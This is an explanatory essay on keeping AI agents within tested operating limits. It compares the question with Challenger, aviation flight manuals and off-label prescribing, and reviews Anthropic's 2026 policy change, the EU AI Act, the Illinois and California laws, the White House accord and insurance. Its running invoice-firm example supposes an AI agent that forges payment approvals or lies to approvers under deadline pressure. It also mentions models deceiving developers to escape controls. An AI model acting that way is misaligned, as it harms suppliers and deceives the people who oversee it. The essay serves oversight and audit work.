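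The company could reply that the old level of human review was unnecessary. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and fixes did not follow AI-written changes unusually often. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they note that these measures miss outages, hidden defects and code that is hard to maintain. NASA was similarly reassured when shuttles kept returning safely. The company also had unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new code repositories, so its experience may not be typical.

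The evidence from public software projects is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers AI projects from 224 organisations. People consistently reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few very active contributors probably account for much of it. For "fleet operators", who use many agents, the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so automation can't fully explain why it is low.

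In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey with 239 valid responses, 77.8% of respondents reported having more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that projects closed most pull requests written jointly by people and AI without explicitly reviewing them. Contributors with little responsibility for the code got these pull requests approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

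### Anthropic's change to its pause pledge

Anthropic changed its safety policy openly in February 2026. Since 2023, the policy had defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each one required. The company had pledged to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer contains that general pledge. It commits the company to delay when Anthropic has a clear lead in very capable models, or when all competitors with such models have strong safeguards that Anthropic has yet to match.

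The main reason Anthropic gives is competition. It argues that if one developer paused while the rest continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, telling Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

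In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) adds that the capability levels proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials ended. Governments had also moved slowly, and the company thought that some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for a developer to achieve alone.

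In the commentary *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, researchers at the institute GovAI, argue that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They expect a report that admits a high risk but defends the release to attract less scrutiny than breaking a pledge would have. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own policies, and they note that Anthropic still largely judges its own progress.

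On balance, they still prefer an honest statement to a pledge Anthropic would not have kept. They already doubted that the company would pause. The old rule also gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level, since that could have triggered a pause. Anthropic also did not lower any safeguards already in place.

The pledge had been weakening for some time. Williams and Freund trace an exception that in 2023 covered only an "extreme emergency" and was later widened to cases where a competitor was about to reach a dangerous level without equivalent safeguards. The policy's record of changes shows that in 2024 Anthropic also began to allow six months of model improvements between full assessments, up from three. Anthropic published its reasons for such changes, and each step was modest compared with the one before.

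This series of decisions under competitive pressure resembles the moving standard at NASA, but the decisions were made openly, so anyone can compare the 2026 policy with the 2023 original. Openness doesn't make them right, though. Once a limit depends on what rivals do, it can move even when the evidence about the model has not changed, and then it no longer works as an operating envelope.

### Waivers, tests and warning signs

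A firm sometimes has good reasons to operate outside its envelope, such as when half the clerks are ill at the end of the year. A waiver is a recorded permission to do so. At the invoice firm, it should state which limit it relaxes and for which invoices, who approved it and why, what extra protection applies, and when it ends. For two weeks, the firm might let the agent prepare payments with only three days left, with a manager confirming each one.

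A waiver's end date is its most important term. If the firm grants two waivers a month and each lasts a month, about two are in force at any time. If they never expire, 24 are in force after a year, and the written envelope no longer describes how the agent works. Waivers should expire automatically, and renewal should require new evidence beyond the fact that nothing went wrong. If staff ask for the same waiver three times, the firm should either test the agent under those conditions or hire another clerk.

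Permanent changes to a limit need testing first. The firm that raised its two-hour limit every quarter can avoid the expense of eight rounds of testing if it expects to want three-hour runs eventually. It can test that length once and run many of the tests in parallel. At 1,500 clean runs for each new length, one round at three hours would take 4,500 hours of agent time, while eight rounds would take about 30,000. The firm could then extend live runs gradually, up to the tested length.

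The person in charge of the limits must also be able to refuse requests to exceed them. That person should not be responsible for sales, the number of invoices processed or the clerks' budget, and should report to someone who can overrule the managers who are. Anthropic's policy has several provisions of this kind. A named officer oversees the policy, and staff can report possible breaches anonymously, including to an executive outside that officer's reporting line. The board receives quarterly updates on these reports. The company must also record noteworthy departures from its stated safeguards and commission an outside review of its procedures about once a year.

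The separation is incomplete because the chief executive, who also answers for the company's commercial results, normally makes the final decision with the officer. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on comparisons with other developers, the board and a separate trust must explicitly approve the risk report. In Vaughan's account of Challenger, engineers with no sales targets also came to accept the damaged seals. This is a reason not to rely on independence alone, so the limit-holder should compare every proposal with the original test results.

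Waiting for accidents is a poor way to detect drift, because when one defence lapses, others may still prevent an accident. The invoice firm can count earlier signs of drift instead.

| What the firm counts | What a rise may mean | A harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Waivers in force, and renewals | The written limit no longer matches the work | A temporary staff shortage |
| Runs that end within 10% of the time limit | Staff are fitting the work to the limit | Larger invoices that take longer to check |
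| Invoices entered with exactly five days left | Someone is changing dates to get invoices accepted | A big supplier with new payment terms |
| Approvals given within a few seconds | Approvers have stopped reading | Simpler invoices |

None of these counts alone proves anything, but each gives the limit-holder a reason to investigate. The firm can test approvers more directly by adding faulty payment requests that the bank will never receive. If approvers pass 10 of 50, they would probably miss about one in five real faults, unless they have learned to recognise the tests. He and colleagues similarly advise companies to set targets for how many code changes people review and how thoroughly, to decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and to monitor which code people no longer read.

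### When limits drive work elsewhere

Narrow limits can defeat their purpose if people work around them. A clerk who can't give an urgent invoice to the firm's agent may paste it into a private AI account, and a customer may move to a supplier with looser rules. Leemann (2011) argues more generally, in *Practical drift and writing safety rules*, that behaviour becomes loose when procedures are too tight. Rasmussen thinks that working close to a known boundary may be safer than demanding an excessive margin, which people will wear away unpredictably.

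The invoice firm can calculate how much evasion would cancel the benefit of a limit. Keeping the 500 high-pressure invoices away from its agent prevents about ten violations a month, if the clerks who take over make no such mistakes. If the clerks secretly gave half of those invoices to an outside AI tool that breaks the approval rule 4% of the time, the tool would cause 250 × 4% = 10 violations a month, and the firm would have no record of how they happened.

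This is a good argument for accurate limits, and for putting the strictest checks where all the work has to pass. If the payment software requires a valid approval record for every invoice, nobody can use an outside tool to pay one without it. The firm can also make the permitted route quicker by keeping a clerk free for urgent cases. It can log every request the envelope excludes, so that it can focus its next tests on the limits staff most want to change.

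Evasion of a limit shows that people want to use the agent in the excluded condition, but not that the agent behaves well there, so it is a weak argument for widening the limit without a test. For example, the deadlines that create demand for urgent payments also push the agent towards forging approvals. A limit should be widened if it excludes work the agent has handled safely in tests, but a limit that excludes untested work may be right even if it is just as unpopular.

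Competition between suppliers is harder for one company to deal with. It does not always lead a company to loosen its limits, since OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 despite its rivals. But Tesla let its drivers choose the road even after the NTSB asked for a restriction. A supplier can lose fewer customers by testing more conditions and permitting more work, but a rival that skips the tests will still be cheaper and accept more jobs. The careful supplier can escape that disadvantage only if customers, insurers or regulators demand the same evidence from both.

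## Who can hold developers and customers to the limits

A developer that tests its model knows how the model behaves under pressure, but the customer sets the deadlines and permissions it works under. The invoice firm may never see the developer's test results, and the developer doesn't know that the firm's approvers go home at four. Both also gain from wider use, because the developer sells more and the firm saves ten minutes of a clerk's time on each invoice. If the agent pays the wrong company, part of the loss may fall on a supplier who had no say in the limits. Someone outside the sale therefore needs the power to check the limits and penalize anyone who ignores them.

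### One manual for maker, operator and regulator

In American aviation, the maker of an aircraft writes its flight manual, the FAA approves it, and pilots must follow it. The FAA's *Flight Manuals and Other Documents* explains that each manual covers a particular aircraft, usually identified by serial number. Makers also publish a general information manual for each model, but the FAA doesn't approve it, the makers don't keep it current, and pilots can't use it in place of the flight manual. Most of what AI developers publish is closer to the information manual, because it describes an AI model rather than the agent a customer has built from it.

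The maker must deliver an aircraft with a current approved manual, under a rule reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Airplane or Rotorcraft Flight Manual*. For airliners, the FAA's *Airplane Flight Manual* (2014) also requires the maker to keep the approved parts separate from the rest, so that nobody mistakes advice for a tested limit. The owner is then mainly responsible for keeping the aircraft airworthy and must have it inspected at least once a year. If a mechanic installs optional equipment, its instructions go into the manual at the same time. The invoice firm would need to do something similar when it gives its agent a new tool.

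A further rule, eCFR's *Civil aircraft flight manual, marking, and placard requirements*, forbids anyone to operate a civil aircraft outside the limits in its approved manual, with one narrow exception. A helicopter's envelope excludes combinations of low height and low speed at which it could not land safely after an engine failure. Pilots of certain helicopters may pass through these conditions briefly at a heliport built over water, if the water is safe for an emergency landing and the helicopter can float. The regulator wrote this exception and its safeguards in advance, rather than leaving the maker and the customer to agree on one.

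Approval doesn't guarantee that pilots understand the limits. The FAA's own handbook misled them about manoeuvring speed before the crash of flight 587. An AI regulator would also have a harder job than the FAA, because there is no agreed pressure test it could use to approve a rated level.

### Off-label prescribing

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug for particular uses, and the maker may market it only for those. But a doctor may legally prescribe an approved drug to any patient for any use, as *Informed Consent and Shared Decision-Making* explains. The Supreme Court has called this off-label prescribing "an accepted and necessary corollary" of regulating drugs without interfering in the practice of medicine.

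Off-label prescribing is very common. *Influence of data disclosures on physician decisions about off-label uses* cites estimates that about 21% of all prescriptions and 50–75% of cancer therapies are off-label. One large study found off-label prescriptions in 62% of children's outpatient visits. According to *Patient-reported Outcomes as a Source of Evidence in Off-Label Prescribing*, 73% of off-label prescriptions had no scientific evidence behind them. Together, the 21% and 73% figures imply that about 15% of all prescriptions are both off-label and unsupported.

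Doctors working outside their specialty may prescribe off-label more often. *Off-label prescription of psychiatric drugs by non-psychiatrist physicians* examined three general hospitals in Germany, where 45.1% of patients who received any psychiatric drug received at least one off-label. Earlier studies had found clearly lower rates on psychiatric wards, but the patients' diagnoses also differed, so the doctors' specialty may not explain the whole difference.

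There are good reasons to allow off-label prescribing. Many drugs have not been tested on children, who still need treatment, and doctors sometimes discover valuable new uses. But a single doctor may see too few cases to tell a drug's effect from a placebo effect or natural recovery. The invoice firm would have the same difficulty judging its agent from 50 urgent invoices handled without a problem.

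A similar freedom has some appeal for AI, because a developer can't test its model in every accounts department, and a customer that runs its own pressure tests may know more about its conditions than the developer does. But a doctor has a licence to lose and can ask the patient for consent, whereas a clerk who gives the agent an invoice due today needs no licence, and the supplier hasn't consented. The freedom is therefore easier to justify for customers that have tested the wider use themselves.

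China has moved in this direction for drugs, with a 2021 law that allows off-label use only with evidence and consent. *Off-label drug use in China after the Physician Law (2021)* reports that among inpatients in one hospital's obstetrics department, the share of off-label use without sufficient evidence fell from 30% in early 2021 to 9% in early 2022. The drop is encouraging, but a before-and-after comparison in one department can't show that the law caused it.

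### What exists for AI

Six arrangements could hold AI developers or their customers to limits, but none requires anyone to measure or state how much pressure a model can take.

| Arrangement | Who can see a violation | What follows one |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts and usage policies | The customer, and the developer in part | Loss of access, or a claim for breach of contract |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk uses | The customer and developer, then the authorities if either reports it | Suspension of use, and possible fines |
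| Illinois's audit law | The auditor and the state, and the public in redacted form | A civil penalty of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| California's auditor laws | The auditor, if a company hires one | Recommended remedies in the audit report |
| White House accord | The company, its outside auditor and its board | The company is expected to fix the problem |
| Embedded evaluators | Evaluators working inside the developer | No penalty in law |

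**Contracts and usage policies.** A developer's usage policy sets conditions on access to its models. OpenAI's October 2025 policy, for example, bars customers from automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as credit and employment without human review. This restricts what the models are used for but not how much pressure they work under. Developers also have trouble detecting violations, since they may see an agent's messages but not the customer's calendar or payment ledger, and they lose revenue if they cut a customer off.

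A large customer could negotiate a contract that requires the developer to state a rated level, supply the test results behind it and give notice before changing the model. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* predicts that the new Illinois law will change contracts with AI suppliers and the checks businesses make before buying. Small customers will mostly have to accept the standard terms and run their own tests.

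Of the six, the **EU AI Act**'s rules for high-risk systems come closest to the flight manual. The developer must state the system's intended purpose, including the specific context and conditions of use. It must also supply instructions that give the system's tested accuracy and describe foreseeable circumstances that could create risks. A business that uses the system, which the Act calls a deployer, must follow those instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer finds a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the developer and the authorities. For a large company, fines for breaking these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

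A developer could write a rated level into the instructions, and its customers would then have a legal duty to stay within it. The Act also covers customers who go beyond the use the developer intended. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, a business that turns someone else's system to a high-risk purpose takes on the developer's obligations.

These duties don't apply yet. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes an amendment that postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit checks. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts, the date is now 2 August 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendment changes the timetable for both developers and users. The duties were postponed partly because technical standards for showing compliance were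 late. If Europe ever requires pressure tests, it will probably do so through such standards.

Systems in use before those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, though different rules apply to public authorities. Developers no longer have to use a common template for their plans to monitor systems after sale (Mondaq, *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026), which may make the plans harder to compare. Paying invoices is not on the high-risk list, so the invoice agent would normally fall outside these duties.

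In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require annual independent audits of AI developers' safety practices, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*. The audit requirement begins in 2028 and covers developers with revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

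The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives auditors access to unredacted documents and bans payment that depends on the audit's result, but developers still choose and pay their own auditors. Developers must publish each model's intended uses and any general restrictions, and can face a penalty for failing to follow their own framework. The state could therefore enforce a rated level that a developer put in its framework. But the developer could later raise that level, provided it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

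The law is aimed at catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers must report within 72 hours if a model deceives them to escape their controls in a way that materially raises such a risk, but this rule wouldn't cover an agent that lies to a customer's approver about a $5,000 invoice. The penalties are also small for companies of this size, with a maximum for a first violation of 0.2% of revenue for a company just large enough to qualify. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* adds that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law.

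TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that the audits would require "highly subjective determinations", as WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports. That is a fair criticism of an audit in which the auditor must judge whether a framework is adequate. It would apply less to an audit of a rated level, because the auditor could count violations and compare the total with a number.

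Two California laws signed in September 2026 regulate AI auditors but don't require AI companies to hire one. From 2029, anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with California law must register with the state, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who, within the past year, was responsible at the audited company for the subject of the audit. Nine days after signing the laws, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an order that brought some deadlines forward by about a year. These rules make it easier to find a qualified auditor, but a company can still pass an audit that doesn't cover pressure.

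**The White House accord.** On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a one-page voluntary agreement with four layers of control (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, have an outside auditor or evaluator check it again, and have a board committee oversee the whole process. The companies also promise to ensure that their models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways.

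That promise identifies a forbidden action but sets no rate and does not specify the conditions in which a company must test for it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord provides neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. The companies are to meet regularly to agree on standards, which could include pressure tests. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) cites Trump's description of the approach as "self-policing".

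Earlier that month, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would match the commitment. Newsom's order also raises the possibility of putting state-recognised verifiers inside the largest developers.

An evaluator who works at the developer could watch tests as they happen and notice failures that never reach an annual audit. That would help most with internal research, where several of the 2026 incidents took place. But the evaluator couldn't see whether an approver is on duty at the invoice firm. Close contact may also lead evaluators to accept the developer's view of what is normal, as Vaughan found among the engineers and managers who worked on Challenger.

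### Making operation outside the limits cost money

Without a regulator, liability can still give a firm a reason to stay inside its envelope. In the earlier example, excluding high-pressure invoices takes about 83 hours of clerks' time a month, which costs $3,300 at $40 an hour. Letting the agent handle them causes about ten violations, which lose $50,000 in total if each loses $5,000. The firm saves money by ignoring the limit if it expects to bear less than about 7% of that loss. This could easily happen if suppliers bear most of the losses, or if nobody can trace the losses to the agent.

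Companies that deploy AI systems can be held responsible for what those systems tell customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay a passenger about 800 Canadian dollars after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about a discount. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case concerned a misleading answer rather than a violation under pressure.

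Legislators have done less to make claims easier. The Illinois bill creates no new right for victims to sue, though it leaves their existing rights intact. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software sold from December 2026, but only individuals can claim under it, so a supplier company that lost a payment could not use it. In California, an audit can help reduce a company's liability for AI harms. If that audit doesn't cover pressure, the company may get legal protection while running its agent far outside tested conditions.

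Insurers could price the risk beforehand. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began backing a policy from the start-up Armilla that covers certain losses when an AI tool performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. Like an envelope, the policy needs a measured baseline, but it measures general performance rather than performance under pressure. Other insurers are moving away from the risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

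An insurer that did measure pressure could charge for it. Excluding high-pressure invoices cuts the invoice firm's expected loss by $50,000 a month, so a fair premium would fall by the same amount. To offer that discount, the insurer would have to trust the firm's logs. The insurer might also refuse to pay for losses outside the envelope, but then a victim could go uncompensated if the firm had no money. A better policy might require the insurer to pay the victim and let it recover a large share from the firm.

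### What a reviewer should ask to see

An auditor, an insurer or a cautious customer can judge an envelope from six records. In these records, an excursion is an event in which a deployed model operates outside its envelope, and re-rating means testing again and redrawing the envelope after a change.

| Record | What it should contain | Sign of a weak answer |
|---|---|---|
| Raw test results | Every run, with the model version, tool names, pressure level and outcome | One overall percentage, or an average breaking point |
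| Exposure estimate | The share of tasks at each level, with its source and margin of error | A description of a typical day |
| Enforcement tests | Attempts to get past each limit, including by staff | A copy of the agent's instructions |
| Excursion log | Every known excursion, harmful or not, and how the firm found it | An empty log, or one that lists only losses |
| Waiver list | The limit, reason, approver and end date of each waiver | Waivers that never expire |
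| Date of last re-rating | The date, and every change since then | A date earlier than the current model version |

The reviewer doesn't have to repeat all the tests. Suppose a developer reports 3,000 clean runs and claims a violation rate below 0.1%. The reviewer writes new scenarios that the developer can't have used in training, runs 300 of them at the same level of pressure, and finds three violations. If the true rate in such scenarios were 0.1%, the chance of seeing three or more would be about 0.4%. Finding no violations in 300 runs would be much weaker evidence for the developer's claim than three violations are against it.

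An excursion log may be empty because nobody has looked for excursions. If emails put the agent under hidden pressure in 2% of the invoices marked as low pressure, as in the earlier example, the firm would have about 1,900 excursions a month. A reviewer who read 200 randomly chosen sessions would have a 98% chance of finding at least one, assuming the pressure is recognisable in the text.

A reviewer can learn more by comparing the records with each other, and with data that the firm's AI team doesn't control, than by reading each one alone. The bank can list every payment the agent made, and the suppliers' invoices show when each was due. If 30 of those payments had fewer than five days left and waivers covered only ten, the other 20 should be in the excursion log. The reviewer can also compare the model version in the test results with the one on the developer's bills. A developer may refuse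 to share its raw results to protect trade secrets, but a customer can still test the agent it has built. The customer should treat any condition that neither of them has tested as outside the envelope.
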